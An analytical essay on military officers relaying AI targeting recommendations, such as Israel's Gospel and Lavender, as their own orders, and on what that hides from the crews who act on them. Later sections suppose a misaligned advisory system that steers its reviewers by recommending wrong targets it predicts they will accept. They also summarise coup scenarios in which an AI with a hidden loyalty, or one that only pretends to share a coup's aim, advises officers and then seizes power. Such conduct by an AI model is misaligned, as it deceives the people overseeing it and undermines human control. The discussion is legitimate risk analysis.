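# Officers who issue AI recommendations as their own orders

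## How an AI recommendation becomes an officer's order

Armed forces use software that analyses intelligence and recommends what to attack or how to carry out an operation. An officer reads the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. If the officer accepts it, it goes out as an order with a commander's authority, and the order need not mention the software. Much of the public discussion dates from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, in which Israel's military has used such tools to search for targets. The military says that humans make the decisions, and its critics reply that a person can approve a recommendation without really deciding anything. The debate seldom covers the pilot or gunner who has to act on the order and may not know that software had any part in it.

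### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or a course of action, which a person may accept or reject. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that such systems can describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; and prescribe, by nominating a target or ranking courses of action. Only prescribing produces a recommendation in the strict sense, but filtering also affects which targets people choose, since an analyst is unlikely to nominate a building if the system has filtered out the images of it.

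Militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees written by hand. Current systems use machine learning and, lately, large language models, which can draw on many sources of data at once. One example is the Maven Smart System, the platform US forces use for targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues for such tools in any work where staff must repeatedly interpret large amounts of mixed data and act on it. An earlier CSET brief explained that commanders want these tools because they have to combine a lot of information quickly when lives depend on the result.

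Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise holds that a decision-support system may feed information to a weapon, but the result is not an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision.

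In practice, the line between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can be thin. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, while in automatic mode the same equipment fires by itself. They also warn that a person who relies too heavily on a decision-support system may come to approve whatever it recommends. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that these systems are harmless aids, because reports from Gaza indicate that they take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The distinction from an autonomous weapon therefore depends largely on the officer who receives the recommendation, and it is mostly formal if that officer examines nothing.

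### One strike, from the data to the crew

This section uses an invented case, a house where an armed group may be storing rockets. The steps from first suspicion to attack differ between armed forces, and accounts of the Israeli steps conflict, but the outline is fairly constant.

Drones, satellites, intercepted calls and informants produce far more material about the neighbourhood than people could read. Noah Sylvia goes through the stages of a strike in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary that the British defence institute RUSI published about nine months into the war. He describes machine-learning models that sort the raw material, pick out people, objects or vehicle movements of possible interest, and convert everything into common formats. The analyst receives the sorted material and has no easy way of noticing what the models wrongly left out.

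Next the software singles out the house. Sylvia expects the output to be a likelihood, such as "weapons store, 80 per cent", rather than a flat yes or no, which would hide the doubt. Fortune (2024) reported, from sources whose accounts it could not verify, that Lavender, an Israeli system that deals with people rather than buildings, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a nomination. Sylvia regards this as perhaps the point where human involvement matters most, since a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. A house that scored 71 and a house that scored 99 can then appear on the same list. The analyst sees an address and perhaps a number, but may not see the reasons for the number, which Sylvia argues both the analyst and the commander need to understand.

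A person then checks the recommendation, and what this check involves is the most disputed point in the sequence. In IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israeli military describes Gospel, its system for buildings and other physical objects, as a tool that suggests where an analyst might look. The analyst must then independently check the basis for the suggestion against its sources and any other relevant ones, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. On this account, the software's suggestion can never be the sole ground for a target. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* relays a press account in which the analyst only confirms the target before it goes to the commander.

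American procedure shows what records a fuller check would leave. Under Joint Publication 3-60, the targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), staff open an electronic folder for each potential target and store the intelligence, planning and legal information there. The target development standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) also require analysts to document their analytical decisions and the supporting intelligence, because nobody can judge afterwards whether an operation worked without knowing the logic behind it. Extra vetting by the wider intelligence agencies is optional, because vetting every target would overload them. The commander asks for it when a target runs a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have a civilian use as well as a military one. The next officer therefore gets a folder with an analyst's conclusion, but it may well not show whether the analyst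 found the target or accepted a machine's recommendation, or how long the analyst took to accept it.

If the house passes, it goes onto a list of approved targets. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post report, describes a "target bank" that holds the Israeli system's recommendations after an analyst has vetted and approved them. The American counterpart is the joint target list, which a target reaches only after a validation board or similar body has checked it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The house is then one entry among many, including some that analysts found without any software. It may stay on the list for a long time, during which a family could move in or the rockets could be moved out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since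 validation.

Target folders are long, so staff condense them into target briefs, and planners build a recommended plan from the briefs. They present the plan to the commander, with the rationale for the choice of targets, and the commander approves it, refuses it or approves it with changes. Under American doctrine, a summary of the plan then normally goes to the joint force commander, who has the final say and so decides from a summary of a plan that was itself built from summaries. The rationale should still be there ("the group stores rockets in this house"), but the score, and the fact that there was one, can drop out without anyone intending it. A commander can open the folder or ask where a target came from, but will not do so for every entry on a long list.

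After approval, staff issue tasking orders that tell the crew which target to attack, with what and when. How much else the crew learns varies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want unit planners to have direct access to detailed information on the target and the reasoning behind their task, which they say improves the planners' work and lets them discuss risks with the people who chose the target. An Israeli unit commander, Colonel Rotem Bashi, told Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* (2026) that headquarters, soldiers and pilots now have the same system with the same data. If so, a pilot today might know more about a target house than a pilot did twenty years ago. But a crew can read why the house is a target, and look at the photographs, without learning that software picked it out first.

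The aircrew can also check the target. American doctrine requires an accurate characterisation of a target before anyone engages it, and the crew may see things that the target folder lacks, such as children in the courtyard, though they cannot see inside the building. For a target that appears suddenly and may soon vanish, the same doctrine allows a much shorter round of coordination and approval, and a single aircraft may find, identify and attack it. This process has fewer handovers at which information can be lost, but also fewer people who might object.

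### Why relaying is not misconduct in itself

Commanders have long issued other people's work as their own orders. A staff of planners, intelligence officers and lawyers drafts the plan, and the commander adopts it, signs it and answers for it. The order deliberately does not credit the captain who suggested the route, because subordinates need to know who has authority and a list of contributors would make that less clear. The American rules on vetting follow similar reasoning. The agencies' comments clarify the risk and uncertainty of a strike, but they do not reduce the risk the commander bears.

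Orders also relied on unstated calculations before AI. American planners have long used models that estimate the damage a weapon will do from the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon falls. Nobody would call it concealment if an order did not name the model. But under American doctrine, the decision to authorise a strike that may kill civilians must not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process".

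An officer who relays an AI recommendation without mentioning its source therefore seems to have done something normal. Treating this case differently requires a relevant difference between software and a captain who gives the same advice. One possible difference is that a commander can ask the captain how she knows, and remembers whether she was right last month. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that software is often harder to question. Smooth interfaces that combine several models hide the computation, so operators find it hard to check where the data came from or how good it is, and end up approving outputs they should be examining. Investigators then struggle to trace what information was available and who ignored it. This is a legal argument about tendencies, and a designer could answer part of it,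 since a system could in principle log every source it used, which no captain does. However, the systems in service may not keep such logs, and people may not read them.

### Terms

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information or a recommendation came from. For a strike on a house, it might be a line in the target folder stating that software nominated the address on 3 May and that an analyst confirmed it from two satellite images. A relayed recommendation is an AI recommendation that an officer issues as an order without saying that a machine proposed it. For example, a commander might order the strike without telling the crew that software nominated the house.

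Endorsement is an officer's approval of a recommendation, which others take to mean that someone checked it. A pilot who sees the commander's approval, for example, assumes that somebody has found out who lives in the target house. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to rejection, as when an analyst makes sure that the form has coordinates in it and clicks "approve". The time spent is a poor test of whether someone is rubber-stamping. Ten minutes spent formatting a folder is still rubber-stamping, while a five-second look at a photograph may be a real check if a red cross on the roof would have stopped the strike.

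Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, separates errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming the software's identification of a house as a rocket store when the pictures plainly show a bakery. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is as good as or better than the alternative. A commander shows it by replacing the software's estimate of how many people are in the building with a less accurate guess because the estimate came from a computer.

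Rubber-stamping and automation bias often occur together, but an officer who thinks the software is bad can still rubber-stamp its recommendation because forty more are waiting. Sylvia, writing about the reported checks in Gaza, suspects a combination of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Training people to distrust the software would help with automation bias but do little about the pressure or fatigue.

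### Four separate questions

Approval rates alone cannot show whether an officer checks the recommendations. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and an officer approves 95 per cent of its output, the officer may be checking perfectly or not at all. Better evidence comes from cases in which the recommendation was wrong and the officer had the means to find out.

Whether the commander and the crew can tell that a recommendation came from software depends on records, briefings and screens, and the answer may differ between them. It does not depend on how carefully an analyst checked the recommendation. A careful analyst can leave the software out of the folder, while a system that labels every machine nomination can show the origin even when the check was careless.

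If subordinates learned that software had proposed a target, some might doubt the order more, others might trust it more, and others might think the source was none of their business because soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders.

Crews who learn of the software's role may grow uneasy and query more orders, but how many errors they catch depends on which orders they query. Suppose that 10 of 100 orders name the wrong target and that uneasy crews query 20. If they have no information that helps them choose which to query, they will on average query 2 of the wrong orders and 18 of the right ones, and 8 wrong strikes will go ahead unquestioned. If the news instead makes them look harder at what they can see for themselves, the same 20 queries might include 7 or 8 of the 10 errors. A survey that asked only whether crews would object would not distinguish between these cases.

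## What an officer's endorsement tells subordinates

A pilot who receives an order to attack a house cannot repeat the intelligence work behind it, so she takes the commander's approval as evidence that a competent person examined the target and would have stopped the strike if something had looked wrong. This is sensible, because an armed force would get very little done if everyone repeated the previous person's checks. The concern is that the pilot will keep trusting the approval in this way after the officer has stopped checking, and that officers are more likely to stop checking when software supplies the recommendations.

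### A worked example

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong, which is close to the error rate press accounts gave for Lavender. A careful officer catches 80 of the 100 and rejects none of the good ones, leaving 920 orders, of which 20 (2.2 per cent) are wrong. Another officer approves everything, so 100 of the 1,000 orders (10 per cent) are wrong. The orders from both officers look the same to their crews, even though crews under the second officer attack the wrong target more than four times as often.

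A crew that does not know which kind of officer it has could at best assume a mixture. If half the officers are careful and half approve everything without checking, 120 of every 1,920 orders are wrong, or 6.25 per cent. The officers who approve everything issue 1,000 of those 1,920 orders because they reject nothing.

An endorsement carries information only if the officer might have withheld it. Before any review, the odds that a recommendation is right are 9 to 1. The careful officer approves every right recommendation but only a fifth of the wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds by five, to 45 to 1. The other officer approves everything, so approval leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

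The difference matters most when the crew sees a possible sign of a mistake. Suppose that such a sign, perhaps a bakery's van in the yard, appears at half of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones. Among the careful officer's orders, it would appear at 10 wrong targets and 45 right ones, so a crew that sees the van faces an 18 per cent chance that the target is wrong. Among the other officer's orders, it would appear at 50 wrong targets and 45 right ones, so the chance is 53 per cent. A crew that believes the second officer is careful will probably dismiss the van, even though the target it is about to bomb is more likely to be wrong than right.

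The example overstates the careful officer's advantage, because a real one would also reject some good recommendations and take longer. It also doesn't address whether AI recommendations make careful officers less careful.

### Why officers might check less

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that officers who cannot slow the flow of decisions will find ways to relieve the pressure, at least in high-intensity war. They compare the officer to an American sitcom character who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. She ends up stuffing chocolates into her clothes, and her supervisor, seeing none unwrapped, orders more speed. An officer might still issue orders under their own name while approving many small recommendations at once, deferring to the software without the required scrutiny, or changing its settings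 without permission, for instance so that it shows less information or handles more cases by itself.

Advocacy groups make similar claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) attributes rubber-stamping by human supervisors to short decision windows, automation bias and the gap between machine and human speed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who must approve a thousand targets in a day is not deliberating. A thousand approvals in a twelve-hour shift would leave about 43 seconds for each.

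These claims about pressure come from reasoning, with little measurement behind them. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited. Evidence from other fields, including medical diagnosis, shows that the bias exists, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. An officer with three recommendations a day, a good interface and a superior who asks questions might therefore check well. Hill and Gerras's prediction is about the opposite conditions, where it seems plausible.

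They conclude, though, that human approval will become a bottleneck that adds delay without adding judgement, and that armed forces will probably end up letting machines decide, so they don't propose more checking. Someone who wants officers to keep deciding could accept the whole diagnosis and ask for fewer recommendations instead. Either course would deal with the pilot's problem, because she would no longer mistake an empty approval for a real one.

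### Counting one source twice

The pilot's mistake gets worse when she believes that two sources agree, because she may be counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a house holds rockets start out even, and a report from the software raises them to 9 to 1. A second report, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise them to 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1 per cent chance of error. But if the second report is a confirmation from an analyst who only copied the software's conclusion, the odds are still 9 to 1 and the chance of error is still 10 per cent.

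Additional signatures can make a recommendation look better checked than it is. If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander all approve a house as a target, the folder shows three people in agreement. But if each relied on the one before, the second and third approvals add nothing to the first, and if the analyst approved without checking, all three add nothing to the software's original score. Most real cases will fall somewhere between independent review and no review. An analyst who looks at photographs has added something, but less than it seems if the software chose which photographs to show.

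When an officer relays a recommendation without saying that it came from software, subordinates find it harder to notice that they are counting the software twice. This doesn't matter if the order is all the crew has, but Colonel Bashi told Ynet that headquarters and pilots now have the same system with the same data, which suggests that pilots have more. A pilot might receive the order, see the house marked as a weapons store on her own screen and feel reassured, without knowing that the order and the mark both came from the software.

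The error can continue after the strike. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes a feedback loop in which the data systems that informed a decision also filter what people learn about its effects, so staff infer outcomes instead of observing them. The models that identified the house as a rocket store might also sort the footage of the explosion. If they mistook a burning gas bottle for an exploding rocket, the record would show that the target was correct, and the next officer would have one more reason to trust the software.

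Provenance records would help here if they showed what each person looked at. The commander could reasonably treat the analyst as a second source if the folder noted that the analyst had read an informant's report the software never processed, but not if it was marked only "Confirmed by analyst."

### Officers who trust the software and crews who do not

The argument works only if officers trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, or they would check it. Subordinates must also trust it less than their officers do, and probably less than it deserves, or learning about its role would not make them hesitate. This is an odd combination, because both groups come from the same society and many attended the same schools and courses. If subordinates over-trusted the software as well, hiding its role would not raise compliance and might even lower it, because they would have obeyed more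 readily had they known.

*The System and the Singularity*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes automation bias as working in two directions. People who assume an expert built a system either distrust it from the start, which wastes the money spent on it, or trust it and stop second-guessing it. The article gives no reason to expect officers to react one way and soldiers the other. Experimental work has found algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel, but this supports the argument only if the aversion is stronger further down the chain of command, since officers who dislike the software are unlikely to rubber-stamp its recommendations.

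Although their personalities don't produce the difference, their positions could. An officer with forty recommendations waiting has a motive to believe that the software is right, while a crew with one target does not. If superiors count approved targets, each rejection hurts the officer's record, but the crew gains nothing from a longer list.

It is harder to predict how responsibility affects caution. The crew member releases the bomb, which might make her more cautious than someone who clicks "approve" in an office. But the commander formally answers for the strike, which should make the commander more cautious, unless a high score from the software seems to offer protection from blame.

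The clearest difference between an officer and a crew is the information they have. The officer may see a score and a map that software prepared, whereas the crew sees the house. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of an error and partly because they trust the automation over their own judgement. The crew may have seen signs that never reached the officer, such as the bakery's van, and can act on them without distrusting software in general.

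Even a crew that thinks highly of the software could want to know whether anyone has examined its recommendation. In the worked example, machine recommendations that the careful officer approved were wrong 2.2 per cent of the time, which is better than many human recommendations would be without a check. The crew doesn't know that nobody checked, and the label "proposed by AI" would be a poor substitute for telling them. If officers carefully checked most machine recommendations, the label could lead crews to doubt orders that had been checked.

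Knowing the source of a decision can also change how people see the person it affects. Hill and Gerras mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged a job applicant less human, for example less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when they learned that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected the applicant. Job applicants are very different from bombing targets, but if the effect carried over, telling a crew that a recommendation came from software could make it care less about the people in the house.

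Knowing where a warning came from helped Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he knew the system was new and untested, discounted the alert and did not report it up the chain. If a superior had phoned him with the same warning as an established fact, he would have lost his best reason for doubt. But Petrov was the person at the screen, not a subordinate further down, and the Center notes that he had only one alarm to weigh and some time to weigh it.

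### The comparison with staff officers

An obvious objection is that commanders have long issued unnamed staff officers' plans as their own. Some surely signed such plans without reading them, and their soldiers trusted the empty endorsement as much as any crew would today. Those who distinguish software from staff can reply that software is used on a larger scale, that the same error can appear in many units' plans, and that there is no one to question about a recommendation.

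Scale is the most convincing of these. A captain who finds targets by hand might produce a few each week, and the commander's review developed around that pace. Software can multiply the number of recommendations without adding reviewers. But the problem is the ratio of recommendations to reviewers, and a headquarters with five hundred captains and one colonel to review their work would have it too. More reviewers or a shorter list would solve it, while telling the crew that software was involved would not give the colonel any more time.

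Recommendations from a single model can share the same error. Suppose 50 captains each recommend one target, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average 5 of the 50 targets will be wrong, and it would be very unusual for more than 12 to be. Suppose instead that one model recommends all 50, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that makes it wrong about every target of this type. The average is still 5, but either none of the targets are wrong or all 50 are. Another officer who repeated the check with the same software would not catch the fault.

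Human staffs also share errors, since they train at the same schools and may rely on the same lying informant, so the difference is one of degree. But I expect it to be large where one product serves a whole army, and that is also where knowing the source of an order would help subordinates most. If crews in three different units each find a greenhouse where they were told to expect a launch site, each will assume it was bad luck. They could recognise a single fault only if somebody had told them that all three orders came from the same system. A record of which orders came from that system would also let engineers correct the fault everywhere at once, which would be impossible if the errors came from 50 captains.

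A commander can ask a captain how she knows something, which is harder to do with software, as already discussed. A captain might also object without being asked. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) asks whether an AI system can be a good subordinate, and points out that armies often expect human subordinates to question or even override unlawful orders, such as a command to harm civilians. It expresses doubt that current systems can exercise that kind of judgement about a superior's instructions. A captain told to plan an attack on a crowded market might object before there was any plan to pass on. If software drafts the plan instead, the force loses someone who might have objected before the plan reached the crew, and the crew does not know that it now has to do more of the objecting.

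This loss is real, but it can be overstated. Staff officers rarely refuse, and developers could build software that declines some requests or flags legal problems. The crew can also still question the officer who issues the order. If they ask "how do we know it's a rocket store?" and the officer can answer from the evidence, it makes little difference whether a person or software found the house. If the officer can only say that the house was on the list, the endorsement was empty, as it would have been if a captain had drawn up the list.

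Kahn (2025), an analyst at CSET, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and that armed forces have never made human control a standard condition for delegating to tools. During a catapult launch from an American carrier, F/A-18 pilots remain responsible but keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of attack more safely than they can. So relying on the machine without interfering is correct for some tasks, and calling it automation bias would be a mistake.

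Trust in the flight computer during a catapult launch rests on a record that targeting software mostly cannot have yet. The Navy has seen a very large number of launches, and a bad one is obvious within seconds. By contrast, it may never become clear whether a destroyed house contained rockets, and if the same data systems supply the answer, there may be no independent check. Kahn might agree, since she also calls automation bias a serious danger. She puts her hopes in testing, doctrine and training, which armed forces can impose on their users more easily than companies can.

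The claim that still holds after the comparison with staff work is that an officer's approval means less when there are too many recommendations for the reviewers to check properly, and that subordinates cannot tell when this has happened.

### When the errors are not random

So far the software's mistakes have been unrelated to what the officer can see. Some look plausible and some look silly, and a careful officer catches most of the silly ones. AI researchers also worry about misaligned systems, whose behaviour serves an aim that neither the developers nor the users chose. When a misaligned decision-support system recommended wrong targets or plans, they would tend to be ones that served its aim. If the system could predict its reviewers' decisions at all, they would also tend to be ones that reviewers accept.

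Suppose that, in the worked example, 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations are ordinary slips and 30 serve the system's aim. The careful officer still catches 80 per cent of the slips, or 56, but only 3 of the other 30. That leaves 41 wrong orders among 941, or 4.4 per cent, twice the earlier figure. Supervisors who tested the officer by planting ordinary mistakes would still measure a catch rate of 80 per cent and conclude that review was working. The 27 missed errors that serve the system's aim would also push in the same direction, while the missed slips would vary in their effects. An officer who approves everything would issue 100 wrong orders in either case, so misalignment mainly reduces the benefit of careful review.

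This can happen in a mild form even if the software has no hidden aim. If engineers train the software on past approvals, it will learn to recommend what officers approve, including the kinds of mistakes they tend to miss.

There is no public evidence of a military decision-support system steering its users towards an aim of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, says that researchers have built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover at the time of writing.

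### Soldiers' refusal as a limit on seizing power

In some of the AI-risk literature, a soldier's willingness to refuse orders matters beyond any single strike. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup needs human soldiers to cooperate. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

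Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Security organisations and the individuals within them can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both of these restraints. The paper also describes politicians who formally decide but look to AI for advice on what to decide, so that human authority survives mostly in name. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly expect militaries to lose control gradually, through many small decisions that each save time or money. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. It also suggests that countries might come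 to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, because fully autonomous forces would lack human compassion.

Most of this literature is about replacing soldiers rather than about soldiers who stay in place and obey an order whose source they do not know. One of Forethought's illustrative scenarios comes closest to the second case. A military has not automated its forces but relies heavily on AI for strategic advice, and most personnel use the same system because it is better than its rivals. A group of senior officers hacks the system so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support and has practically happened. Forethought adds that if such a system had a hidden loyalty to someone, that person could have every copy advise officials to support the coup.

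Officers who believe this advice would pass on what they took to be sound judgement, without being part of any conspiracy, and their subordinates would see orders from people they had trusted for years. The point about subordinates is an inference, because Forethought's scenario covers the advice and not how orders look further down, but it follows fairly directly from the worked example. Subordinates will refuse an order only if it looks wrong to them, and a trusted officer's endorsement makes it look less wrong.

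The advice may serve the AI system's own aims. Forethought's analysis includes the possibility that a human stages a coup with the help of an AI system that only pretends to share the aim and later takes power itself. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* at the web forum LessWrong thinks the risks of a human coup and an AI takeover are linked, because someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it.

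There are good reasons to doubt this argument. Soldiers refuse most readily when an order is plainly wrong, and an order to fire on parliament is plainly wrong no matter who drafted it. Concealing the source could matter only for orders that look ordinary, and a seizure of power must at some stage require orders that don't. Refusal is also a less dependable limit than the argument implies. Forethought cites a count of over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in many of them the soldiers who took part knew who was giving the orders.

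Other sceptics doubt the technology, or at least its reach inside armies. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) repeats a criticism made since the Cold War, that conflict is too complex and uncertain for ambitious military automation to work as planned. Kahn regards AI as a normal technology, subject to the usual bureaucratic delays, and a slow, quarrelsome bureaucracy is poorly suited to a sudden coup. Forethought concedes that its scenarios need AI far more capable than any that existed when it wrote. A coup depends above all on coordination, and many copies of an AI system advising officers in different places might struggle with that too, though this doubt is weaker when all the copies are the same model.

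Double counting could also weaken Forethought's proposed safeguards. Forethought wants orders to autonomous weapons to pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or to need the approval of several senior ones, so that no one person controls enough force for a coup. This works if the officials judge separately, but if they all consult the same AI adviser, five approvals may amount to one, and the arrangement will look safer than it is. Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, which would reduce this problem if officers in different parts of the hierarchy used different systems.

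## Testimony about AI-generated targets in Gaza

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Israeli intelligence officers who worked with two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, during the war in Gaza and told journalists how they and their colleagues approved the systems' output. Most of them spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said. Their accounts differ on how long a review took, and the famous figure of 20 seconds per target is one of the least well supported.

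### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, reported that the software draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms. The algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and return the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging around a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

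The Israeli military has publicised Gospel, its AI targeting system. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, notes that Israel had acknowledged using the system in a short war in 2021. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that Gospel finds fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software produced 100 a day.

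These figures do not show that Gospel chose most of what Israel bombed. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, cites the military's announcement that it hit more than 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. At 100 a day, Gospel would have supplied 3,500 of them, less than a quarter. But in a press release of 2 November 2023, the military said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, so either Gospel produced targets much faster than Kohavi said or the military counted sites that analysts already knew about. GRIP adds that nobody can say whether the destruction would have been smaller without AI. RUSI has doubted that Gospel is as sophisticated and autonomous as press reports suggest.

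Lavender identifies people as possible targets. It became public through +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with its Hebrew sister site Local Call. According to the investigation's sources, developers fed the software data on known members of Hamas's armed wing and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it then searched the rest of the population for similar characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing address often could raise a person's score. Each of these clues is weak on its own, since many people in a war zone move house, so the software's usefulness depends on how well it combines them.

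In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Three people told the Washington Post that Lavender gives scores. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants, after which staff set the threshold for an attack. He was talking about the 2021 war, and the quoted passages do not name Lavender, so the military could reply that he meant something else. Even so, the denial is hard to reconcile with his description of the kind of tool Israel had.

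UPI (2024) questions whether calling the software a "database" makes much difference. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The military answers that a potential target is not an approved one, and that an analyst has to examine each person first. Whether analysts did so matters more than what the software is called.

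### The account of the six officers

+972 Magazine relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets for assassination. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October 2023 the army extended the bombing of homes to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank. Staff could follow the old procedure for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands.

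About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90 per cent had the affiliation with Hamas that the software had predicted, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. After that, the sources said, officers had to treat a marking by Lavender more or less as an order, and did not have to ask why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. For those it classed as junior militants, the only check on whether the person was a valid target was to confirm that he was male. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women, so any woman on the list must have been marked by mistake.

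If staff checked 300 people and found 90 per cent correct, the true rate for the whole list would probably be between about 87 and 93 per cent. But the result applied only to the list at the time, and an officer whom the magazine calls B. said the list kept changing. On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to return police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold would normally bring in more errors, and there is no report that anyone repeated the check.

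It is also unclear what the 90 per cent measured. +972 Magazine first describes it as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but later treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's armed wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so someone could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the term just as loosely, they would have counted such employees as correctly identified.

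### Where the 20 seconds comes from

B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", did dozens a day and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. That stage was the check that the target was a man, which he said an officer could do by listening to a voice. A review of the likely harm to civilians still followed, although other sources said that fixed limits on civilian deaths had replaced most of the judgement at that step.

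Later reports attributed the claim to more than one officer. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *The Machine Did It Coldly*, the Guardian's companion report, attribute the same remark to "another Lavender user". Within weeks, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* referred to "intelligence officers", in the plural, who had admitted to spending 20 seconds. The Guardian relied on testimony from the same six officers, which +972 had shared with it before publication. A reader who saw the figure in two respected outlets could easily have counted one man's estimate twice. A pilot makes the same mistake when she treats her order and her screen as separate sources although both repeat the software's recommendation.

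The male check was not pure rubber-stamping, because it could lead an officer to reject a target. But it caught only cases where the person was a woman, such as a wife using a militant's phone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are wrongly marked and that 30 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 30 women and leaves 70 wrong targets among 970, or 7.2 per cent. According to B., the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss this error because the voice on the phone would still be male, and the army would bomb the wrong man's home.

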